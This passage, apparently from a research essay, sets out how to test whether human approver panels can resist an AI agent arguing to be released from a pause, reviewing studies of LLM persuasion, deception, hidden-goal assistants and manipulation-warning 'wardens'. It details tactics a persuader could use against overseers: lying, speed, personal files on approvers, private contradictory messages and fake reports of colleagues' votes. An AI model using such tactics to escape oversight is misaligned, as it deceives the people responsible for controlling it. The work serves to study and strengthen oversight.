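*Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the value of discussion depends on the question. In the experiment, 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh judged political claims and general facts in groups of five, by majority vote. Each member earned a dollar if the group was right. Only some groups could chat before voting, for up to three minutes.

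Burdea and Woon had first asked everyone for their private beliefs, so they could sort the statements by difficulty. On hard statements, where fewer than 40% of people initially leaned toward the correct answer, chat raised the groups' accuracy from 22% to 44%. On easy ones, where more than 60% did, it lowered accuracy from 92% to 83%. Across all statements, accuracy rose from 53% to 60%.

With chat, individual votes on the easy statements became more accurate, rising from 77% to 81%, but the groups' decisions became less accurate. Five independent voters who are each right 77% of the time produce a correct majority 92% of the time, the same as the silent groups. At 81%, independent voters would have reached 95%. The groups that chatted reached only 83%, so their members' mistakes must have been correlated, with several people in the same group voting wrong together.

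A request from a skilled persuader is likely to resemble a hard statement, because it is designed to mislead most people. In Burdea and Woon's experiment, 67% of individual votes on hard statements were wrong without chat and 56% were wrong with it. Discussion therefore seems to help groups that use majority rule, as theirs did, but under unanimity it could make a panel less safe even if each member judged more accurately. Suppose an illegitimate request fooled people at those rates. Three independent approvers who each held a veto would wrongly grant it 30% of the time. After a discussion, they would grant it 18% of the time if their votes stayed independent, which is unlikely, and up to 56% of the time if they always ended up agreeing.

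### Second opinions on an AI's advice

No AI took part in these experiments, but in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people received advice from an AI and, in some cases, a second opinion from another person. They had to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 reviews.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, those who always saw a second opinion were less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer to decide. A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results, even when Lu and colleagues told participants that the second opinion came from another AI. For an AI that recommends its own release, these effects would mean fewer wrongful releases and more wrongful refusals.

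A third experiment, with 336 people, let some of them ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once followed the AI's wrong advice less often than similar people who had no second opinions, and they did not reject more of its correct advice. This pattern appeared only when the people giving the opinions usually agreed with the AI. The evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments because participants chose whether to ask. An approver whom a persuader has completely convinced may also see no reason to ask.

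The AI in these experiments gave a one-word verdict without arguing for it. The people who supplied the second opinions had read the reviews without seeing that verdict, so it could not have misled them. Two approvers who have both spent an hour talking to the billing agent can't offer each other an opinion free of its influence, but an approver who has seen only the logs could.

### Whether approvers should talk, and when

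A panel whose members never talk keeps the full benefit of whatever independence they have, but one member's misunderstanding can block a legitimate request. If members talk before anyone votes, the first confident opinion may decide the outcome, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the others had doubts. Schikora's procedure avoids this by having people choose separately before they talk or see each other's choices. A panel experiment could do the same and measure how often discussion changes refusals into approvals and approvals into refusals.

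Making a first refusal final would have held Schikora's pairs to 24% of corrupt deals instead of 47%, if their first choices had stayed the same. It would also have made the Stanford students reject two thirds of the true posts. One compromise, which none of these researchers tested, is to let an approver withdraw a refusal only after someone produces a new fact that the panel can check, such as the missing repair ticket.

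## Mixing legitimate and illegitimate release requests

An experimenter who sent a panel only illegitimate requests could not tell good judgement from a habit of refusing. An approver who refused every request unread would get a perfect score, and so would any panel that required unanimous approval and had one such member. Even with ordinary approvers, adding people with vetoes would usually seem to improve the panel, because each one is another chance of a refusal. The Stanford experiment revealed the drawback of separate vetoes only because the students judged true posts as well as false ones.

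Research on misinformation has run into this problem. After playing games that train them to recognise fake news, people find it less believable. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a dispute over why. An early reanalysis suggested that players had simply become more suspicious of all news. A later one, covering 33 studies and more than 37,000 people, found that they had become better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without becoming more suspicious overall. Testing either explanation requires ratings of reliable news as well as fake news.

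### Writing matched pairs

The legitimate and illegitimate requests should differ only in the facts that decide the case, so that the test measures judgement. Suppose the company's rules let the billing agent open only the systems listed on its repair ticket. In one version, the ticket lists the customer database, so the approvers should let the agent resume. In the other, it lists only the invoice templates, so they should refuse. The alarm, the deadline, the number of customers affected and the length of the logs stay the same. The persuader also gets the same instructions, but its messages will differ because in the second version it has to hide or explain away the ticket's contents. The test should keep that difference, since a real approver might notice it too.

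Each approver should see only one version of each pair, because anyone who saw both would know where to look. Half the approvers can get the legitimate version and half the illegitimate one, with the halves swapped for the next pair. *Great expectations* (Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff, 2021) used similar matching to study how people search a screen for hidden letters. It changed a single shape to turn one type of display into another, and spread the matched displays over different parts of the session.

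Planted test cases can be recognizable by features unrelated to what they test, as has happened in airport screening. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images. About a third (34%) contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had placed it in a bag. A screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well without being good at finding weapons. Similarly, if the illegitimate requests are always urgent, approvers might learn to identify them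 by their urgency.

The right answer to each request has to come from the written rules and from facts that the experimenter settles before the persuader writes anything. Otherwise a good argument could change the experimenter's mind too. Two or three people who did not write the requests could read the complete files, with no messages from the persuader and no time limit, and decide each case. If they disagree, the experimenter should rewrite the request or drop it. For example, a ticket that an engineer approved ten minutes after the alarm would be a poor deciding fact, because sensible people could disagree about whether the agent may now resume.

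Even if a right answer exists, approvers may be unable to find it in the time they have. Giving the same material to people who decide without hearing from a persuader tests this. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu and colleagues, included such a group in its main quiz experiment. The 180 people in it answered alone and got 70.2% of the questions right. The researchers had estimated the difficulty of their questions from a pilot in which 35 people answered five questions each, or about three answers per question. In the main experiment, 12 of the 54 questions were so hard or so easy that the solo group's accuracy on them was below 10% or above 90%.

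They suggest that future studies aim for 50% accuracy, so that persuasion can raise accuracy as much as lower it. That may suit trivia, but people could get 50% on yes-or-no release requests by guessing, so a wrongful release would be weak evidence about anyone's judgement. It might be better to use requests that careful readers with unlimited time nearly always get right, and that approvers working alone at normal speed get right perhaps three times in four.

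One true-or-false item in the published list of quiz questions calls Hancock the first "singer" of the Declaration of Independence and gives "true" as the answer. If the quiz contained the same misprint, anyone who noticed it and answered "false" would have been marked wrong.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) includes a cleaner pair of requests, written for simulated conversations. A guard protecting a classified file has to check a passcode, which the honest requester knows and the dishonest one does not. The right answer is beyond dispute, but the guard, like a launch officer, only has to compare codes. The billing agent's ticket is a compromise, because the approver has to find the relevant line and resist an explanation of why that line doesn't matter.

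Approvers may also want to answer something other than yes or no. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, built a test from 40 genuine and fraudulent emails and let people keep an email, bin it or seek further information. They scored both the frauds people missed and the genuine emails they wrongly suspected. In a panel experiment, an approver might likewise ask for the ticket or offer the agent access to a single table. The experimenter should record these answers but also ask for a final yes or no, because it would otherwise be unclear how to count them.

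### Separating judgement from strictness

When a test includes both kinds of request, an experimenter can analyse the approvers' decisions with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each request gives the approver an impression of how legitimate it is, and that the approver says yes if that impression is above some cutoff. Legitimate requests make a better impression on average, but the impressions from each kind of request follow a bell curve and the two curves overlap, so with any cutoff the approver will approve some illegitimate requests and refuse some legitimate ones.

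Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. To calculate it, one converts each approval rate with the function z, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. For the lone approver assumed earlier, who grants 85% of legitimate requests and 40% of illegitimate ones,

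d′ = z(0.85) − z(0.40) = 1.04 + 0.25 = 1.29.

Someone who could not tell the two kinds apart would have a d′ of 0, whether they approved everything, nothing or a random half.

The criterion, c, measures strictness:

c = −½ [z(0.85) + z(0.40)] = −0.39.

At 0, the approver makes both kinds of error equally often. The approver leans towards approving if the value is negative and towards refusing if it is positive.

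Including legitimate requests shows how much of a panel's protection the company could get by telling its one approver to be stricter. Two independent approvers with vetoes would grant 16% of illegitimate requests and 72% of legitimate ones. One approver with the same d′ of 1.29 could also get down to 16% of illegitimate requests, but would then grant only 62% of legitimate ones. The panel's advantage is therefore the extra ten percentage points of legitimate requests it grants. A test with only illegitimate requests would show just the fall from 40% to 16%, which a stricter single approver could also achieve.

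| Who decides | Illegitimate requests granted | Legitimate requests granted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 40% | 85% | 1.29 |
| One stricter approver | 16% | 62% | 1.29 |
| Two approvers, independent errors | 16% | 72% | 1.58 |
| One slightly stricter approver | 28% | 76% | 1.29 |
| Two approvers, ρ = 0.5 | 28% | 79% | 1.38 |

If the two approvers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain shrinks to about three points. A company might reasonably decide that this gain doesn't justify a second salary, and give its one approver firmer instructions instead.

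These figures assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true of real impressions. An experimenter can check by asking approvers for their confidence as well as their decision, as Liu and colleagues did on a scale from 0 to 100. Counting only the approvals given with confidence above 50, then above 60, and so on, shows what each approver would have done at many levels of strictness. The experimenter can then compare the lone approver and the panel at the same rate of wrongful releases.

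d′ cannot be calculated directly when an approver grants all or none of the requests of one kind, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common remedy is to replace a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of requests of that kind. If an approver refuses ten legitimate and ten illegitimate requests, both rates become 5% and d′ is correctly 0. But if 19 requests are legitimate and one is illegitimate, an approver who grants all 20 gets rates of 97% and 50%, and a d′ of 1.94, which looks better than the careful approver's 1.29. When illegitimate requests are rare, the experimenter should therefore analyse all the approvers' decisions in one statistical model rather than score each approver separately.

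### Truth and deception in the same quiz

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues mixes honest and dishonest persuasion in a way that a panel experiment could copy. Its main part had 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions, and quiz-takers earned money for correct answers. Of the quiz-takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader during the quiz, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker picked the answer they were arguing for.

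For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one, and only the persuader knew which. The quiz-takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that the advice "may or may not be helpful."

Quiz-takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. With human persuaders, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude was significantly more persuasive for both right and wrong answers, although its advantage shrank during the quiz. These rates are close to the 85% and 40% assumed for the billing agent's lone approver.

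Some people would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so the solo group is needed to see what the persuaders changed. Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy from 70.2% to 82.4%, and its deceptive ones lowered it to 55.1%. Human persuaders moved it to 78.0% and 62.4%. (Accuracy under truthful persuasion is lower than the rate of agreement probably because a third of the question pool concerned future events, such as petrol prices. Nobody yet knew those answers, so the persuaders argued for or against the current trend.)

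In signal detection terms, these accuracy figures give a d′ of 1.06 for people working alone, 1.09 with a human persuader and 1.06 with Claude. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but it suggests that both persuaders made people more willing to agree without changing how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude would therefore have seemed to damage people's judgement if every question had been deceptive, and to improve it if every question had been truthful.

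A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Its truthful arguments raised people's accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6%, and its deceptive ones lowered it to 57.8%. The model was significantly better than the human persuaders at deceiving people, but not at leading them to correct answers. This comparison with humans is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first experiment.

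The quiz-takers were answering trivia questions and could not check anything because the rules banned web searches. An approver with access to the logs should do better. But both models are about two years old, and a newer one may well be more persuasive.

### Honest and dishonest assistants

Wachowiak and colleagues tested something closer to a release decision. They recruited 120 people online and gave each of them four tasks in random order, with an AI assistant to talk to in each. The assistant was honest in two of the tasks and had a hidden goal in the other two. The honest assistants were included to make people less likely to conclude that the AI was always manipulating them. The assistant with the hidden goal was Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from December 2025.

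In one task, people chose between two job candidates, and the dishonest assistant favoured the weaker one. In another, they picked one of three investment funds, and a dishonest broker promoted a poor fund with high fees. In a third, they chose between a bold business plan and a safer one, and the dishonest assistant pushed the bold plan even though it might pay less, according to the data. In the task most like the billing agent's case, a coding assistant asked for access to files to build a website. It needed only limited access, but the dishonest version tried to get access to the user's whole home directory.

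The dishonest assistant succeeded 65.4% of the time. For some participants, a second model, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the conversation and sent them private warnings when it detected signs of manipulation. This "warden" could not block anything. With a warden, the dishonest assistant's success rate fell to 30.4%. The rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task, 38 in the business task and 19 in the hiring task, though the drop in the hiring task could be due to chance.

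With an honest assistant, the warden reduced how often people made the right decision by 8.6 points. Most of the drop came from the hiring and investment tasks. The warden tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation, and it treated honest advice about the best expected return as suspicious. In the business task, people with a warden made the better choice more often. In the file task, they were less willing to grant justified access, but they usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the file the assistant needed. A company might be happy with that result, though a strict yes-or-no count would record it as a wrongful refusal.

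The warden probably helped people tell honest requests from dishonest ones, rather than only making them more suspicious. The fall from 65.4% to 30.4% is a shift of 0.91 standard deviations. If the warden had only made people stricter, the same shift would have lowered a 90% approval rate for honest requests to about 65%, a loss of 25 points, but the actual loss was 8.6 points. Strictness alone could explain so small a loss only if people with an honest assistant had made the right decision about 99% of the time.

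The calculation is only suggestive because the two kinds of case were not matched pairs. In the hiring task, the dishonest assistant succeeded if the user hired the weaker candidate, while the honest one succeeded if the user hired the stronger. In the file task, the two assistants asked for different things. Both versions of each request from the billing agent would be for the same permission, so the two approval rates would be directly comparable.

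### How often requests should be illegitimate

In both experiments, about half of the cases were deceptive. An even split gives the most information for the money. If 60 approvers judge 20 requests each and half of the requests are illegitimate, they make 600 decisions about illegitimate requests, and a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If only one request in 20 is illegitimate, they make 60 such decisions, and the margin is about 12 points. The true margins are somewhat larger, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

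Outside the laboratory, a paused agent might send a hundred honest requests for every dishonest one, and people get worse at catching things that seldom occur. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) pointed out this danger in searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which lowering the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

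A missed knife corresponds to a wrongful release, and a false alarm to a wrongful refusal. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity shifted people's criterion. When targets were rare, people became much readier to say that nothing was there, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The size of the effect is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and because the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

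If approvers behave in the same way, an even split will make a panel look safer than it would be in use. Suppose each approver became more lenient because illegitimate requests were rare, and approvals of legitimate requests rose from 85% to 94%. With d′ still at 1.29, wrongful releases would rise from 40% to 60% for a lone approver and from 16% to about 37% for two independent approvers.

A second person may not solve this problem, because rarity can make both people lenient at once, but the evidence is mixed. In one series of experiments, summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, having two people search together did not help. Only one of the seven remedies in that series worked. It inserted short bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026)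 note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that another study found a benefit from a second searcher.

It is also unclear whether these findings apply to reading messages. The closest test probably involves fraudulent emails. In *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate earlier reports that people miss more fraudulent emails when they are rare. Fraudulent emails made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails participants saw, and Wei found no significant difference in misses, sensitivity or criterion. However, no group saw 50%, so the result does not show that a test at 50% would predict performance at 1% well.

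An experimenter could therefore run most of the study with an even split and add a smaller group for whom illegitimate requests are rare. That group would see too few illegitimate requests for the experimenter to measure its rate of wrongful releases precisely, but plenty of legitimate ones. If it approved a noticeably larger share of the legitimate requests than the main group did, that would suggest it was more lenient, and the experimenter could estimate its wrongful releases as in the example above. The estimate assumes that d′ stays the same, which seems to hold for baggage and mammograms but nobody has established for arguments.

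The share of requests that are illegitimate also affects how useful a second approver is, even if nobody's behaviour changes. If 10 of 1,000 requests were illegitimate, adding a second independent approver would prevent between two and three wrongful releases and cause about 126 more wrongful refusals, or roughly 53 for each release prevented. If half the requests were illegitimate, the second approver would prevent about two wrongful releases for every extra wrongful refusal. Researchers should therefore report the two error rates separately, rather than as a single accuracy score, so that each company can apply its own estimate of how often its agent will misbehave.

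A company could also raise the rate of illegitimate requests by planting some among the real ones. Becker and colleagues tested this approach in four experiments in which students searched for rare letters. Extra trials with known targets made people better at finding the real ones, mainly by making targets seem more common. But in an experiment with two possible letters, the benefit was clear only for the letter planted often. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Planted requests with false tickets might do little to prepare approvers for an agent that tells the truth about its ticket and lies about something else.

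### What to tell approvers about the rate

Approvers will form some expectation about how many requests are illegitimate, whatever the experimenter says, and small differences in wording can influence it. Cox and colleagues told one group of students, correctly, that each display would contain "1 or 2 targets". They told another group that each display would contain up to two targets and that students would find "0, 1, or 2", but kept everything else the same. When a display contained only one target and it was a hard one, the first group found it 83% of the time and the second group 70%. The second group gave up sooner, so it had less reason to revise its belief that many displays were empty. The gap lasted through all nine blocks of the experiment, and students were never told whether their answers were right. Cox and colleagues tested the groups one after the other instead of assigning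 students at random, so some of the gap may have another cause.

*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reviews evidence that simply telling people that targets are rare can also make them miss more. An experiment that compares one approver with a panel should therefore give both identically worded instructions. Otherwise, a difference caused by the wording could look like an effect of the panel.

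The advice that Liu and colleagues gave their quiz-takers is a good example to follow, because it was true and included no number. For release requests, experimenters might tell approvers that some requests meet the rules and some do not, that the proportion varies between participants, and that they should decide each request on the evidence. The statement about proportions would be true if the experiment included the smaller group with rare illegitimate requests. Giving an exact figure would be worse, because an approver who knew that half of the requests were illegitimate would be far more suspicious than one at a real company, and might refuse the last few because the earlier ones had seemed fine.

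Feedback after each decision would also reveal the rate. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback was associated with a larger shift towards missing rare targets, presumably because people kept hearing that there had been no target. A company seldom finds out quickly whether it was right to refuse its agent, so approvers in the experiment should not learn whether their decisions were right until the end.

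Approvers can also infer the rate of illegitimate requests from the order of the requests. Each participant in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues met exactly two dishonest assistants, so anyone who guessed the design and had already caught two could safely trust the rest. Liu and colleagues avoided this by deciding separately for each question whether the persuader would lie.

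## Choosing and instructing the language model persuader

A panel may refuse most illegitimate requests because its members judge well, or because the language model arguing with them was weak, badly instructed or not trying to persuade them. An experimenter has to rule out the second explanation before attributing the refusals to the members' judgment.

### Whether the model will argue at all

Developers train their models to decline harmful tasks, and a model may treat helping an AI system escape oversight as one of them. The persuader may therefore decline to argue for an illegitimate request, although a system that was actually trying to resume would not. If the persuader declines, the approvers will probably refuse the request, and a careless evaluator would credit the refusal to their judgement.

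Such refusals also exaggerate the value of a second approver. Suppose approvers wrongly release the billing agent 40% of the time when the model argues for it and never when the model declines, and that it declines in 30% of conversations. A lone approver then wrongly releases the agent 28% of the time. If two approvers have separate conversations, and the model's refusals and the approvers' decisions are independent across them, both approve 7.8% of the time. The second approver appears to prevent 72% of wrongful releases, but would prevent 60% if the model never declined.

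A model might also argue wholeheartedly for legitimate requests and half-heartedly for illegitimate ones. Approvers could then tell the two apart by tone, and their d′ would be higher than against a determined persuader.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which measures a model's willingness to persuade separately from its success. One model is told to persuade another, which plays a person who doubts the claim. A third model judges whether each message tries to persuade, and a fourth checks for outright refusals, so each message counts as an attempt, a refusal, or neither. Of the 600 claims, the 100 about AI systems undermining human control are the closest to a release request.

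Of the ten models in the main comparison, only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused to argue for claims of that kind. A model can also argue for an act that it refuses to help with. GPT-4o tried to persuade people to commit 59 of 100 plainly harmful acts, although it refused every direct request for help with them.

Newer models may refuse more often when told to persuade people of false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used APE's judging model in experiments on people. GPT-4o tried to promote a conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, but the later GPT-5.2 almost always refused. An experimenter should therefore test whether the exact model complies with the exact requests before recruiting participants.

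APE's judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages, but it was no better than chance at rating persuasive effort on a 100-point scale. A rough substitute would be to count the factual claims the persuader makes for each version of a matched pair. A persuader that makes twenty claims for the legitimate version and five for the illegitimate one is probably holding back on the second.

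The experimenter should label every message, not just the first, because Kowal and colleagues found that attempts to persuade became less common over ten turns as conversations drifted or the model started to flatter its listener. The model may also concede to the person it is supposed to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* dropped six questions on which this happened most often. In a release experiment, the agent might concede that its ticket doesn't cover the customer database. The experimenter should log concessions separately from refusals and replies that make no case.

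If the model refuses some requests, it is better to replace the model or those requests before the test than to delete the refusals afterwards. The model may refuse the most blatant requests, so deleting those conversations would leave a set that is unusually hard to judge. Any remaining refusals are best reported next to a release rate that includes every conversation. If no ordinary model will argue, a developer could supply a version without the usual safeguards. Costello and colleagues tested such a version of GPT-4o. It raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points out of 100, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary version, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing safeguards seems to affect whether a model will argue much more than how persuasive it is.

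### Which model to use

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the largest study of what makes models persuasive, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in the initial training went with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more. Two releases of GPT-4o, presumably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points. An experimenter should therefore record the exact release, not just "GPT-4o", and keep it fixed throughout the study.

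Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the persuader drafted at least a dozen replies, and the software sent the one this model scored highest. This increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 for commercial ones, and it made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. They estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. A panel experiment that uses a standard model with a one-line instruction may therefore be testing approvers against a much weaker persuader than is already possible.

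Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But claims were less often accurate under the fact-heavy instruction. With the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

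That advice does not carry over to every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models released in 2025. In the first, the same fact-heavy instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13. In the second, it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Claude and Grok did slightly better with the instruction. People changed their minds more in conversations where the model suggested a concrete action, though this may be partly because models suggest actions to people who are already changing their minds. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes.

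Claude models were the most persuasive overall in both experiments, and Grok 4 was the least. On the minimum wage, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 17 points and Grok 4 by 11. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is of limited use for choosing a persuader today. The size of the gap is more informative, because it suggests that two laboratories could reach different conclusions from the same panel experiment if they used different models.

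A model's ability to change political opinions is also an imperfect guide to its ability to influence release decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier research in which a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. The safest course is to first try several models, each with a few different instructions, on a small set of release requests. The main experiment would then use the most successful combination of model and instructions on new requests and new approvers, because luck would inflate its result in the first trial.

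### Tactics and lies

An experimenter may need to give the model only a goal, not a list of manipulative tactics. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition they gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use tactics such as false urgency and appeals to fear. In another they gave it the same goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone.

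The researchers counted tactics in the policy conversations and found them in 30% of replies with the explicit instruction and 9% without it. Yet the two conditions had similar effects on people's views and actions about public policy. For investments, the conditions differed on one of four measures. For health supplements, the explicit instruction reversed more people's preferences. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, but this doesn't show that they caused it. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, which is another reason to choose a persuader by testing it on release requests.

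Permission to lie makes more difference. Costello and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Its arguments for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points when it was free to lie, and by 4.6 points when it was told to use only accurate arguments. That instruction had little effect on how well the model argued against the theories, nearly all of which were false.

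Hackenburg and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. But their model already made false claims without being told to, and the instruction raised their share by only 2.5 percentage points. Also, a political position usually has some true facts to support it. An illegitimate release request is more like a conspiracy theory, because the deciding fact counts against it. A truthful billing agent would have to leave out what its ticket lists and rely on nobody checking the ticket.

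The main experiment should therefore let the persuader lie, whichever version of a request it is arguing for. The persuader should not be able to alter the ticket or the logs, because approvers would then have no way to find the right answer. Approvers will need those records to detect lies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought it had made things up.

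### How long and how fast it may talk

The same experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, suggest that speed is a large part of a model's advantage. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models replied almost instantly with 294 words. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and beat the debaters even after the debaters had trained against them.

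The researchers then limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limit reduced the models' persuasion by 4.2 points, although their conversations had as many turns as before.

An approver who faces 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation gets one every 23 seconds, which is too fast to check them against a log. The main experiment should probably leave the model's speed unrestricted, since a real agent would gain nothing by slowing down. An additional group could face the same model limited to about 50 words every 90 seconds. If the limit prevented as many wrongful releases as a second approver does, the company would have a much cheaper safeguard.

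Giving panels of different sizes the same total time with the persuader can skew the comparison between them. If a lone approver gets 15 minutes and three approvers share 15 minutes, each of the three has less chance to ask questions, and this alone might make the panel do better or worse. Giving each approver a separate conversation of the same length avoids this problem. If the approvers share a conversation, the experimenter could lengthen it and record how much each approver reads and writes.

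### What it knows about each approver

Studies disagree about how much a persuader gains from knowing its listener. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's existing opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions also details such as age and party. This added only 0.4 points. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 900-person study by Salvi and colleagues in which the odds of persuasion were 81% higher for GPT-4 with personal information than for a human without it. Some of that advantage may come from GPT-4 rather than the information.

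Neither study required the persuader to work out what its listener knew. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a game that did. Theory of mind is the ability to understand others' behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. The persuader had to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. In some games it could see what the listener already knew and valued, and in others it had to ask.

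The first listener was a program that answered questions honestly and changed its choice only in response to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, won 65% of games when it could see the listener's knowledge and values, but only 6% when it had to find them out. Human persuaders won 22% of games when they could see this information and 29% when it was hidden. In the games with hidden information, they asked more questions and revealed fewer facts than o3.

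When the listeners were human, o3 no longer needed to ask for information about them to win. When people played a role with assigned values, o3 won 51% of the games with hidden information, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though this gap could be due to chance. When listeners used their own values, o3 won 43% of games without information about them and 94% with it. This last comparison rests on only 23 and 18 games, respectively, and is no longer statistically significant if the researchers relax their rules for excluding data.

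A persuader that rarely asks questions will probably make much the same case to every approver, which should make their errors more correlated. One with a file on each approver could talk to the database engineer about permissions and the customer service manager about invoices. This might reduce the correlation but increase each person's chance of being fooled. If approval must be unanimous, the greatest danger is that the file helps the persuader convince the most sceptical member, whom a general argument would not have convinced.

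The experiment should include one condition without files on the approvers and one with roughly the information a long-serving agent would have, such as each approver's job, past decisions and stated reasons. A third condition could give the persuader a file on the wrong person. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) made a similar comparison between personalised, generic and falsely personalised written charity appeals. If the wrong file worked as well as the right one, the persuader would be benefiting from a personal tone rather than useful information. Newer models may also ask more questions than o3 did, and counting the questions in each conversation would show whether they do.

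### Private or shared conversations

None of these experiments tested a persuader on several listeners who had to decide together. In the economic models described earlier, where the persuader cannot lie, private messages give it no advantage under unanimity but a large one under majority rule. The billing agent, however, could lie in private, telling one approver that the repair began before the alarm and another that it began afterwards, or telling each that the other had already agreed. In a shared conversation the approvers could catch the contradiction, but they would also see one another being persuaded.

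If the persuader talks to each approver privately, the experimenter also has to decide whether it remembers its conversations with the others. Copies of a model that share no memory cannot use one approver's objections to prepare for the next, so the experiment becomes several single-approver tests run side by side. Shared memory is the better default because a real agent would probably remember.

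The experimenter should log false reports of a colleague's vote separately from other lies, because a company can easily prevent them by showing votes only in its own approval system. If the experimenter compares private with shared conversations, the rules about approvers talking to one another should be the same in both. Otherwise it would be unclear whether the persuader's access or the approvers' discussion had changed the result.

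### Comparison persuaders

One group should have no persuader, like the solo quiz-takers in Liu and colleagues' study. Its members would see the alarm, the ticket, the logs and a bare notice that the agent has asked to resume.

The contest with expert persuaders used neutral chats as its control, which makes the groups spend their time more similarly. For release requests, small talk would take time that approvers could spend on the logs. It therefore seems better to give everyone the same total time and let the group without a persuader use it for reading.

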